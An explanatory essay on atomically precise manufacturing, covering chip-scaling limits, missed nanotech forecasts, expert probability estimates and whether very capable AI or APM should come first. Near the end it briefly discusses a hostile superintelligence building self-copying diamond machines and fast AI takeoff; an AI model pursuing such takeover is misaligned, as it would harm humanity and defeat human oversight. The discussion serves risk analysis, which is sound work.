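The plans for transistors look much less impressive than these trends. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, published a new roadmap in May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions. Multiplying the gate pitch by the height of the standard circuit blocks (cells) gives a rough measure of the area a piece of logic needs.

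| Process | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The planned factor of 3.2 in twelve years is 1.7 doublings, or one about every seven years if there are no delays. At the old pace of Moore's law, there would have been six doublings in that time.

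Most of the later gain comes from stacking. Today a chip's two types of transistor sit side by side, but imec expects chipmakers to put one on top of the other from about 2033. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports that TSMC has already made memory cells this way that take up about 30% less area. The drawback is heat, as one would expect from Frank's argument, since twice as many transistors in the same area give off about twice as much.

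Researchers are also looking for a material to replace the silicon in the transistor's channel, because electric charge moves much less easily through silicon when it is very thin. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* describes crystals that come in natural layers about 0.7 nanometres thick and should keep conducting well at that thickness. Such a layer has an atomically exact thickness without anyone having to position individual atoms, so it would provide one of the benefits people hope to get from APM. Growing the layers and connecting them to the rest of a chip is still difficult.

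TSMC's plans through 2029 show that the gains from each new process have become small. TSMC (2026) says that its A13 process will save 6% of area compared with A14, which enters production a year earlier. An improved version of its 2 nm process will be 3 to 4% faster, or use 8 to 10% less power. A14 should perform 10 to 15% better than the first 2 nm process at the same power, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026), and the company's chief executive says that developing such a process and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Wong, Koch and Chiang write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl".

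TSMC promises much larger packages, which mount several chips side by side on one base. Its largest now cover 5.5 times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure. It plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and 40 times in 2029 with a wafer-sized version. A bigger package mostly means more silicon, which costs more and draws more power, but it also shortens the distance data has to travel. TSMC expects optical links inside the package to save more power, using half as much as links that plug into the circuit board.

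Specialisation explains a good part of the gap between the 49% annual growth in computation per dollar and the roughly 10% annual growth in planned density. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits designs made for AI work as well as better manufacturing, with extra gains from circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers and from shorter number formats. Some of these gains can happen only a few times. Designers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, and only two halvings remain before they reach a single bit.

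There is more to gain from cutting overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors are there to do this arithmetic, it uses about ten times the minimum. A designer can remove some of the excess, but the chip will then do fewer things.

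### How much room is left?

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary chips could ever become. They assumed that the chips still erase information at every step and still store it as electric charge, and they added up the two main uses of energy in an operation:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. The researchers gave each quantity a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply voltage, and sampled from the ranges many times. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is 207 times that of the H100, or 7.7 doublings. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction.

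With every quantity in the middle of its range, switching the transistors takes about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation and charging the wires takes slightly more. Transistors that used no energy would therefore only about double the chip's efficiency if the wires stayed the same. The capacitance of a given length of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so progress depends on making the wires shorter or lowering the voltage.

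The B200 already performs about 2.25 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which is within a factor of about 130 of the estimated limit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in 14 or 15 years. If the true limit is five times lower, they would reach it in just under ten years, and if it is five times higher, in about 19. APM is therefore probably not needed for the next decade of progress in computation per joule. It isn't obviously needed for computation per dollar either, though the slow growth in density makes a decade of 49% annual improvement look optimistic.

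Ordinary chips at their limit would also rival general-purpose mechanical computers in energy efficiency. They would perform about 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule, compared with Drexler's figure of 10^16 instructions per joule for rod logic. A general-purpose mechanical computer that needed dozens of instructions for each operation would therefore be less efficient than the chips. The specialised rod-logic accelerator would still be more efficient at arithmetic by a factor of about 17,000, or 14 doublings, if its friction were as low as Drexler calculated.

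The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, optical connections and carbon nanotube wires. Atomic precision might help with all three, but engineers are already working on them without it.

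## When might atomically precise manufacturing arrive?

At the current pace of research, APM is probably many decades away, if it's possible at all. In the 1990s, some advocates expected it by 2007, 2010 or 2015. Later estimates are more cautious but come from very few people, and one of the few researchers to give probabilities calls them "very made up". The biggest uncertainty is how much very capable AI would speed up the work.

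### Dates that have passed

In June 1992 Drexler testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and its chairman, Al Gore, asked how long the technology would take. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler hated this kind of question but had an answer ready. He said fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post written around 2023 by a computational physicist, collects several more predicted dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his warnings about AI, wrote in 1999 that Drexler's rough estimate in 1995 was 2015, and that his own guess was 2010 at the latest. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s, published a four-step timeline. The table also includes a 1993 *Wired* magazine forecast, which is in Elon University's database of old predictions.

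| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler | Large-scale applications in about 2007 | None |
| 1993 | *Wired* | Computing devices of molecular size around 2015 | Transistor gates in Intel's 18A process are 50 nm apart |
| 1995 | Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology in about 2015 | No nanofactory |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | The same, by 2010 | No nanofactory |
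| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Diamond mechanosynthesis, then programmable assembly, then parallel assembly, all by 2023 | Small carbon structures on silicon in 2026 |
| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories by 2030 | None of the main machines exists |

Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to score. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over once transistors stopped shrinking, by 2019, and that hasn't happened. More recently, according to Nautilus, he predicts that medicine will start adding more than a year to life expectancy every year in 2030. But he credits that to AI-led drug and medical research, so it isn't a forecast for nanofactories.

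The Nanofactory Collaboration did not get past its first experiment. Nearly all its members were theorists. The one experimental group, Moriarty's at Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, an experimenter can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or a push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. No one had anticipated this problem in the careful calculations about diamond-building tools. The group switched to silicon after about a year and did much better.

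Pessimists have made mistakes too. One physicist wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard, and that the field was "fairly dead". Three years later CBN Nano Technologies, where Freitas and Merkle now work, reported placing dozens of pairs, though on silicon rather than diamond.

### What does a missed date prove?

A predicted date for APM combines a claim about physics with guesses about money, effort and difficulty. If the date passes without APM, at least one of these was wrong, but we can't tell which from the missed date alone. For example, we can't infer anything about friction between diamond surfaces from the absence of nanofactories in 2007.

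Drexler and Jones gave Open Philanthropy different explanations for the slow progress. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether APM is feasible and how to achieve it. Jones thought the science was hard, although he acknowledged that ambitious, uncertain projects struggle to get funding. There is evidence for both explanations. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, another non-profit in the field, had about $2,000, which is too little to build a new industry. But the Nottingham group had a suitable microscope and a lot of experience, and it still did not succeed with diamond.

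The missed dates do count against another of Drexler's arguments, that the world could hardly avoid developing the technology. As Reason describes it, he argued that many routes lead to molecular manufacturing, including protein engineering, scanning probes and self-assembly. Each step would pay for itself, so people who didn't care about the final goal would do much of the work, and once the goal was within reach, nobody would be able to resist it.

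So far, commercial payoffs haven't driven much progress towards APM. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, sees few commercial uses for the first few steps. A profitable field can also grow for decades without getting much closer to a nanofactory. Protein engineering, for example, has made great progress, but Snodin notes that nobody had yet used protein structures to position and assemble other molecules.

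### The 2007 roadmap

The advocates' most organised attempt at a plan was Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007). Battelle is a large research non-profit that helps to run several US national laboratories, three of which hosted workshops for the project. The project took three years and involved more than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). In an article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology roadmap for atomically-precise manufacturing*, a scientist from one of the laboratories explained that the aim was to fill in the steps between existing laboratory work and large-scale APM.

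The executive summary says that experts disagreed strongly about how fast progress would be. It is more definite about demand, stating that keeping up with Moore's law would require wider use of atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less", which meant by 2022. Chipmakers continued past 2022 without it, still making chips with ragged lines and randomly placed dopants. This mistake was more damaging than a missed date for a nanofactory, because a chip industry that needed atomic precision to continue would have paid to develop it.

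The technical recommendations have held up better. Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle called for microscope tips with a reproducible atomic structure, and for tools that transfer atoms or molecules in a known arrangement and can detect when they have done so. CBN's standing molecules largely meet both requirements. The roadmap also recommended developing compact instruments that could work in arrays, which the Texas group is now trying to make, and ways to inspect and repair defects atom by atom.

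### Estimates since 2015

Open Philanthropy based its 2015 investigation mainly on conversations with five people and described it as shallow. Drexler and Phoenix thought APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone thought it was further off. The published summary gives no probabilities, and its author disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler.

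Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years, although a well-organised and properly focused effort might achieve them. He was right that they would not arrive by 2025. Nobody can test his claim about a focused effort unless somebody makes one, and in 2022 Snodin was still aware of little research aimed explicitly at APM.

Snodin, who has a relevant PhD and had spent the equivalent of about nine months full-time on the subject, gave probabilities, mostly for "advanced nanotechnology". This includes APM and any other nanoscale machinery that can manufacture about as well. To qualify, a system has to make complex, high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produce its own weight in three days or less. Computer chips already sell for far more than $1,000 a kilogram, so a system that missed the cost target could still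 be very important for computing.

| Question | Snodin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Are complex, fast and stiff APM machines feasible in principle? | 50% |
| Could such machines also meet the cost and speed targets? | 5–25% |
| Is advanced nanotechnology of any kind feasible in principle? | 20–70% |
| If it is feasible, what is the median arrival date? | 2110 |
| Will it arrive by 2040, without transformative AI coming first? | 1–2% |
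| Will it arrive by 2040 at all? | 4–5% |

(Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.)

The median date of 2110 assumes that APM is feasible. If the chance of that is 50%, the chance of having it by 2110 is 25%. Snodin also guesses that researchers have come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that pace the other 90% would take 315 years, so a median of 2110 assumes that progress will average three to four times that speed. Snodin cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2013 guess of roughly 100 to 300 years.

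*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2022), a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, repeats Snodin's figures for feasibility and for 2040. The profile is based mainly on Snodin's post and Open Philanthropy's report, so its agreement adds no independent evidence. 80,000 Hours itself says the timing is "really hard to say". *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a physicist, gives a guess of at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all.

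These are a handful of people's judgements, and nobody has derived them from a measured trend. Even the funding is uncertain. Snodin guessed that between $10 million and $100 million a year was fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology, mostly at Zyvex and on a project at the Canadian Bank Note Company. Jones had earlier told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. That is $15 million a year, close to the bottom of Snodin's range. Jones would have started by funding theorists of molecular machines rather than microscopes.

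Snodin didn't think scanning probes were the most promising approach, but thought that if the technical work turned out easier than it looked, surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely reason. The Canadian results of 2026 came from scanning probes. They are a reason to move the estimates earlier, but only a little, because the pattern had just 18 atoms.

### Milestones on the way to a nanofactory

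A list of things to watch for is more useful than dates this uncertain. At least five large gaps separate today's demonstrations from a nanofactory, and different evidence would show progress on each.

**Repeatable three-dimensional parts.** Moriarty pointed out in 2023 that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. CBN's four-atom chains barely change that. Better evidence would be a solid block several layers deep, made many times from the same design, which kept its shape at room temperature. A second laboratory should also be able to make it. Images of the top surface could miss a wrong bond inside, so the researchers would also have to measure something that depends on the interior, such as stiffness.

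The equivalent on the soft route would be a protein or DNA machine that puts building blocks where a program specifies. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes a molecular arm, made by chemists in Britain, that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down at another site. But the arm responds to chemical changes, such as in the acidity of the liquid, and makes only one movement.

**Operation without human correction.** About one in 15 of CBN's carbon transfers failed. At one placement a minute, software that stopped for help at each failure would need a person about every 15 minutes. Two useful measures of progress are how many placements an instrument completes between interventions and what share of its own mistakes it can repair. A machine that worked unattended through a weekend and produced a correct part would be a large advance even if it were no faster than a person. Oak Ridge's AI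 system is a step in this direction, although it positions whole molecules instead of making bonds.

**Many tools in parallel.** An array of 1,000 tips should make about 1,000 times as much as one tip, with the same yield. If the yield falls or each tip needs its own technician, a bigger array is little advance. Tools can also interfere with each other. In calculations by the Nanofactory Collaboration, two carbon-carrying tools that touched tip to tip would fuse, and a tool that touched the side of its neighbour would pull off hydrogen and become useless. CBN's molecules sometimes took hydrogen from a nearby site in a similar way. Shvydun and colleagues regard scaling up as a huge barrier because a larger system built from the bottom up has many more points at which it can fail.

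The simplest tool that makes tools would be a microscope that builds a better tip for itself. Evidence of success would be a second-generation tool that works at least as well as the first, followed by a third without the second's errors. A set of machines that can make all of its own parts is much harder to build. Drexler described to Open Philanthropy a possible intermediate stage, in which a machine controls a molecule's position while random motion in the surrounding liquid turns it the right way round. Designers could then postpone the most complicated part of the handling.

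Almost all of the wait is for the first nanofactory. Drexler calculated that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. Even if copying took 10,000 times as long as he calculated, it would take about four months.

One milestone would be **a product that sells early**. Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle suggested starting with sensors, computer devices, catalysts and medicines, because a small quantity of a fairly simple structure can be worth a lot. The evidence would be convincing if a customer paid for a part because its atoms were in the right places, and the maker spent the income on better tools. Research grants and sales of microscopes to other laboratories would be weaker evidence. This milestone could come at any point in the sequence, and it would probably change the outlook more than any of the others.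 Until then, APM research depends on a few patrons who might lose interest.

Outside observers would probably notice these milestones. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought APM was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless a government developed it in secret. Snodin expects many years of obvious activity by both companies and universities. Even a secret project would probably be noticed by informed people, Snodin thinks, because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. Snodin acknowledges that AI could make these expectations wrong.

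### Would advanced AI shorten the wait?

Most of Snodin's probability for 2040 already depends on AI. It includes a 16% chance of transformative AI by then, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would deliver it in the time remaining:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%

Adding the 1–2% for arrival without transformative AI gives the total of 4–5%. Snodin invites readers to substitute their own numbers. The 16% dates from before the release of ChatGPT, and many people would now choose a higher figure. Raising it to 50% gives 10% instead of 3%, and raising it to 80% gives 16%. The 40% affects the result just as much and rests on even less evidence, since it is a guess about how much one technology that doesn't exist could help to develop another.

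AI has already improved predictions of how proteins fold, which is useful for the soft route. Machine-learning models can speed up some chemical simulations and make larger ones practical. Moriarty has suggested using AI to classify microscope images, restore worn tips and position atoms. AI could also do much of the design work in advance, so that the first working factory would have products ready to make. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a list of such preparations, including a programming language for molecular devices, a catalogue of simulated parts, and complete designs for products such as computers and solar cells.

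The essay *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies* makes the strong claim in its title, but also says readers can ignore the prospect of these technologies for most practical purposes, because other advances from AI would have much the same policy implications.

Some writers on AI risk expect far more. Yudkowsky has suggested that a hostile superintelligence could, at a minimum, build self-copying machines from diamond-like material and spread them through the atmosphere. In a post that is mainly a reply to this scenario, the physicist argues that AI would run into the same obstacles that stopped the Nanofactory Collaboration, and that laboratory work would hold back even a very intelligent system.

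Simulation is one of those obstacles. The exact quantum equations for a reaction can be solved only for tiny systems, so chemists use approximations, which can disagree. In one simulation, a germanium-tipped tool left its pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface in only one run out of five. A later paper by the collaboration reported that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* finds the second result suspicious, because leaving the carbon behind takes more energy than pulling it away again. An AI might well find a better approximation, but it would need measurements to confirm that the approximation was better.

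Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't save. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. Suppose these jobs take up a fraction p of a research programme's time and AI does everything else instantly. The programme then runs 1/p times as fast, so 60 years of research would take 30 years if p is a half and six years if p is a tenth. The disagreement about AI is largely about p, which nobody seems to have measured for this field.

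AI could reduce p itself by choosing more informative experiments or running many automated instruments at once. That helps most when the experiments are independent, and less when each step needs the product of the one before. A single microscope would still need almost four years to place the atoms in one of Drexler's robot arms. A hundred microscopes could make a hundred arms in that time, but they couldn't finish one arm sooner unless somebody had a way to join separately built pieces.

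One commenter under the post gave a million superintelligences about a 50% chance of producing some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5% chance of producing one made of diamond-like material. The physicist thought it unlikely. Both admitted that their numbers were guesses. Their more useful disagreement was about laboratories. The physicist argued that an AI relying on laboratory staff would have to work at human speed, and that a specialised automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years because people would have to build it. The commenter replied that people could act as the AI's hands, and that the automated laboratory might take a couple of years at most.

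The physicist's low opinion of near-term AI deserves less weight now. It rested partly on experience with the tools of 2023, which mostly helped with writing code and funding applications, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. This progress weakens the argument about laboratories much less, because more capable systems still need microscopes.

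## Is it safer for AI or atomically precise manufacturing to come first?

Most writers who have compared the two orders think it would be safer for very capable AI to come before APM. They argue that a well-controlled AI could help people manage the dangers of APM, whereas APM would do little to make AI safe and might make dangerous AI easier to build. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much each technology would change the risk from the other, which nobody has measured. AI is so far ahead that it will probably come first whatever anyone prefers.

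### What could go wrong with APM?

A nanofactory that could make most industrial goods from common materials could also make weapons and more nanofactories. Open Philanthropy guesses that some of the most worrying products would be new types of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Designers could build and test each prototype on the spot, so they might develop new weapons faster. Terrorists and other small groups could mass-produce weapons cheaply.

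Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a country with a large enough lead in APM might multiply its weapons so fast that it gained a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would have a reason to use force before that happened. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom reports an argument that APM would be even less stable than nuclear weapons, because each side would have strong incentives to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

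In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) think these fears may be overstated. Of the world's roughly 200 countries, they point out, just ten have made nuclear weapons, and eight of those ten stayed out of any unlimited arms race. But nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find. Bostrom notes that nanotechnology would need neither, so the history of nuclear weapons offers limited reassurance.

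APM could also make cameras, microphones and other sensors too small to notice and cheap enough to scatter by the million. Police could use them to find terrorists, citizens could use them to record police abuses, and a dictatorship could use them to detect dissent. Umbrello and Baum's worst case is an oppressive world government with no rival left to challenge it. They can't tell whether the overall effect of such sensors would be good or bad, partly because people disagree about the value of privacy.

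The most extreme danger is a self-copying machine that destroys living things. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked possible causes of human extinction roughly by probability, though only as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) fourth. By misuse he meant someone maliciously releasing bacterium-sized machines that feed on organic matter. He ranked an accidental release sixth because engineers could prevent one, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild.

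Others who have studied APM worry less about runaway replicators. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that they would have to be designed deliberately. Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try to make them eventually, but both men consider other dangers more likely and expect them sooner. Jones and Marblestone regard a grey-goo catastrophe as distant and perhaps unlikely. Umbrello and Baum think it too unlikely to matter much, because few people want to destroy all life and those few probably couldn't do it. Cheap weapons are therefore the more widely shared concern, although Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* still lists molecular nanotechnology among the technologies that seem to threaten humanity's survival.

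### Changing the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a response he called *differential technological development*, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's passage and comments on it line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

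Bostrom argues that somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and would make a lot of money, and that no ban can prevent every violation. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do only a little harm, but a single violation could be fatal if it released machines that copy themselves in the wild. Governments and funders might still be able to affect how fast each technology develops and which comes first. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

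He also put superintelligence on the list of technologies to promote. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce many other risks. In particular, it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. If people without AI would need ten years to get from the replicators to the defences, and AI made the work ten times as fast, the dangerous period would last one year.

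### Bostrom's case for AI first

Bostrom returned to the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument assumes that people will eventually build both technologies. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help to prevent a disaster with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first and goes well, people still face the risks of superintelligence, and nanotechnology will have done little to reduce them.

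Yudkowsky (2008) makes a similar argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He says that the right order depends on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and has little to do with which is more dangerous in itself. He thinks AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but not the reverse. He also doubts that people could count on developing defences against nanotechnology in time without AI, because attack is usually easier than defence. For example, guns existed for centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion.

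Bostrom's book adds a distinction between state risks and step risks. (Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* calls the latter "transition risks", according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.) A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. If the risk is r a year, the total over T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

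A risk of 0.5% a year adds up to 4.9% over ten years and 14% over thirty. A step risk comes from getting through a particular change, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk.

A world in which many groups can make APM weapons would face mostly a state risk, while Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence as mostly a step risk. If a well-controlled superintelligence could end the danger from APM weapons, reaching it sooner would shorten the world's exposure, which favours developing AI first. But the risk of the step itself depends on how well people prepare, and that favours taking more time over AI. The distinction between state and step risks therefore helps clarify the choice but doesn't settle which technology should come first.

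### Does cheap computing make AI more dangerous?

APM might make AI riskier by making computers much more powerful. Yudkowsky thinks more computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding, because brute force can replace some of the insight, but doesn't help them make the AI safe. He therefore considers any technology that makes computing cheaper harmful on balance.

Yudkowsky probably overestimates how powerful the hardware would be. He writes that molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. At Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second per brain, the roughly 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 add up to about 1.3 × 10^26. A rod-logic computer as efficient as Drexler calculated would need about 13 gigawatts to match that. Even the almost fully reversible design by Merkle and colleagues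 would need about 100 kilowatts, which is a lot for a desktop computer. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require so large a gain, because even a hundred times more computing power would let developers succeed with cruder methods.

*Superintelligence* also warns that better hardware would bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Better hardware might encourage developers to use methods they don't understand well, and it would let smaller teams compete. If plenty of powerful computers were already available when somebody found the right software, the AI could go very quickly from below human level to far above it. AI researchers call this rise a "takeoff", and a fast one would leave people little time to correct mistakes. Umbrello and Baum quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a very fast takeoff is unlikely but becomes more probable as supporting technologies improve. He therefore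 wants advanced AI to come as early as possible relative to nanotechnology.

Bostrom acknowledges that better hardware has also had benefits. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, gives his example of personal computers, which led to the internet and in turn to a community that studies the risks of AI.

Experience since 2008 supports half of Yudkowsky's argument. Developers have made much better AI by using more computing power, without understanding in detail how the resulting systems work. But researchers also use computing power to improve safety, by running many tests, examining what happens inside a model, and having one AI system monitor another. The effect on risk depends on whether extra computing power improves AI's abilities faster than it improves safety. Silicon chips probably have another decade of improvement left. If they provide enough computing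 power for very capable AI, APM would add less to the danger than Yudkowsky expected.

### Reasons to prefer APM first

If AI comes first, there will be less time for safety research. APM is probably decades away at the current pace, so putting it first would mean delaying very capable AI for decades. Researchers could use that time to find better ways of controlling AI. It is uncertain how much they would achieve, because some of the work requires studying advanced systems that wouldn't exist yet.

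AI might also bring APM soon afterwards. In Bostrom's argument this is an advantage, because defences would arrive quickly too. But people would have less time to agree on rules for nanofactories, and attackers might be the first to benefit. Nielsen objects that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom's argument is strongest if one well-controlled superintelligence has a large lead over everyone else, and much weaker if dozens of companies and governments have AI that can design weapons and none has AI that can reliably stop those weapons.

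APM might also improve AI safety by making surveillance easier. Some writers have proposed monitoring research groups to find anyone building advanced AI without adequate precautions, and APM could provide cheap, tiny sensors for this. Umbrello and Baum mention the idea but warn that such monitoring could do more harm than good because of its effects on privacy and international relations.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom prefers that AI come first, with one exception. APM might make it possible to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which is known as uploading. Anyone who would trust an uploaded person more than an AI to become the first superintelligence has a reason to want APM first. Yudkowsky thinks somebody would most likely build an AI before anyone was uploaded, because a world able to scan and run a brain would have far more computing power than an AI needs, and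 probably better brain science too.

### Effects on other risks

Umbrello and Baum object that the argument for developing AI first assumes APM would be harmful without an AI to guide it. They test this assumption by reviewing the main parts of society that APM might affect, but they don't quantify the effects.

| Area | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Umbrello and Baum's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
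| Material wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Unemployment, inequality, fighting over the new wealth | Modestly good |
| Environment | Cleaner factories, cheap solar panels, removal of carbon dioxide from the air | Easier strip mining and deforestation | Very good |
| Military | Cheap precision weapons that could replace nuclear ones | Powerful arsenals for terrorists and rogue states | Tentatively good |
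| Surveillance | Detection of terrorists and risky research | Oppression | Unclear |
| AI | Better monitoring of AI developers | Faster takeoff | Bad, perhaps very bad |
| Space travel | Lighter and cheaper spacecraft | None discussed | Good but not urgent |

They lean towards thinking that APM would be good overall, mainly because it might solve climate change. Cheap solar power could replace fossil fuels and also run machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. But they admit the conclusion would reverse if the dangers from rogue groups or AI were large enough.

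The environmental benefit looks smaller now than it did in 2018. Umbrello and Baum wrote then that solar power still couldn't compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. It has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity in many countries without APM. APM might still make carbon removal affordable, but a technology that arrives in several decades will come too late to prevent much of the warming.

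Their objection also leaves most of the case for AI first intact. A technology can do more good than harm and still carry a small chance of catastrophe, as nuclear power would if it made nuclear war slightly more likely. If AI could remove most of that chance, waiting for AI would still make APM safer. Their list of benefits matters instead because waiting would delay those benefits. If APM would reduce the risk of nuclear war, for example, each year of delay would be another year at the higher risk.

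### A model of the two orders

A small model makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. It uses four quantities:

- a is the chance that the arrival of very capable AI causes a catastrophe, if APM doesn't exist yet.
- n is the chance that APM causes a catastrophe, if very capable AI doesn't exist yet.
- f is the number by which AI multiplies the risk from APM when AI comes first. If f is 0.2, AI removes four-fifths of that risk.
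- g is the number by which APM multiplies the risk from AI when APM comes first. If g is above 1, APM makes AI more dangerous.

Humanity has to get through both arrivals safely, so the chances of avoiding a catastrophe multiply:

AI first: total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − fn)

APM first: total risk = 1 − (1 − n)(1 − ga)

If a = 0.10, n = 0.05 and f = 0.2, the total risk with AI first is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9%. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With APM first, the total depends on g. If better computers make AI 20% riskier, g is 1.2 and the total is 16.4%. If the extra time and better monitoring halve the risk from AI, g is 0.5 and the total is 9.8%. The two orders are equally risky when g is about 0.62.

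When the risks are small, AI first is safer if approximately

n(1 − f) > a(1 − g)

The left side is the APM risk that AI would remove, and the right side is the AI risk that APM would remove. Changing the invented numbers can move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumptions | Total risk with AI first | AI first is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.10, n = 0.05, f = 0.2 | 10.9% | g is above 0.62 |
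| AI doesn't affect the risk from APM (f = 1) | 14.5% | g is above 1 |
| AI doubles the risk from APM (f = 2) | 19.0% | g is above 1.47 |
| AI is much more dangerous (a = 0.50) | 50.5% | g is above 0.96 |
| AI is much less dangerous (a = 0.01) | 2.0% | g has any value |

When a = 0.50, the risk from APM hardly matters, and APM first would be safer if it reduced the risk from AI by just 5%. People who think AI is extremely dangerous should therefore care mainly about g and give little weight to the argument that AI would make APM safer. This is a little surprising, because they might expect AI's effect on APM to matter most, given that AI is the more powerful technology.

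The length of the gap between the technologies also matters, because a long delay to AI might make the world more dangerous overall even if it made AI safer. At a state risk of 0.5% a year, n = 0.05 corresponds to about ten years with APM but without very capable AI. If the gap were thirty years, n would be 0.14. With g at 0.5, the total risk would then be 18% if APM came first, compared with 10.9% if AI came first.

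The model treats "catastrophe" as a single outcome and leaves out other risks that either technology might reduce, such as nuclear war and pandemics. It also assumes that f takes one value, although the value would depend heavily on who controlled the AI. Better estimates of a and n alone wouldn't settle which order is safer, because the answer also depends on f and g.

### Can anyone choose the order?

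Yudkowsky points out that speeding up a technology is much easier than slowing one down. One well-funded group can speed up research, but slowing it down usually takes a political movement with broad support, and stopping it completely may require everyone to cooperate. He therefore suggests asking how much people can realistically change the speed of each technology, and working within those limits.

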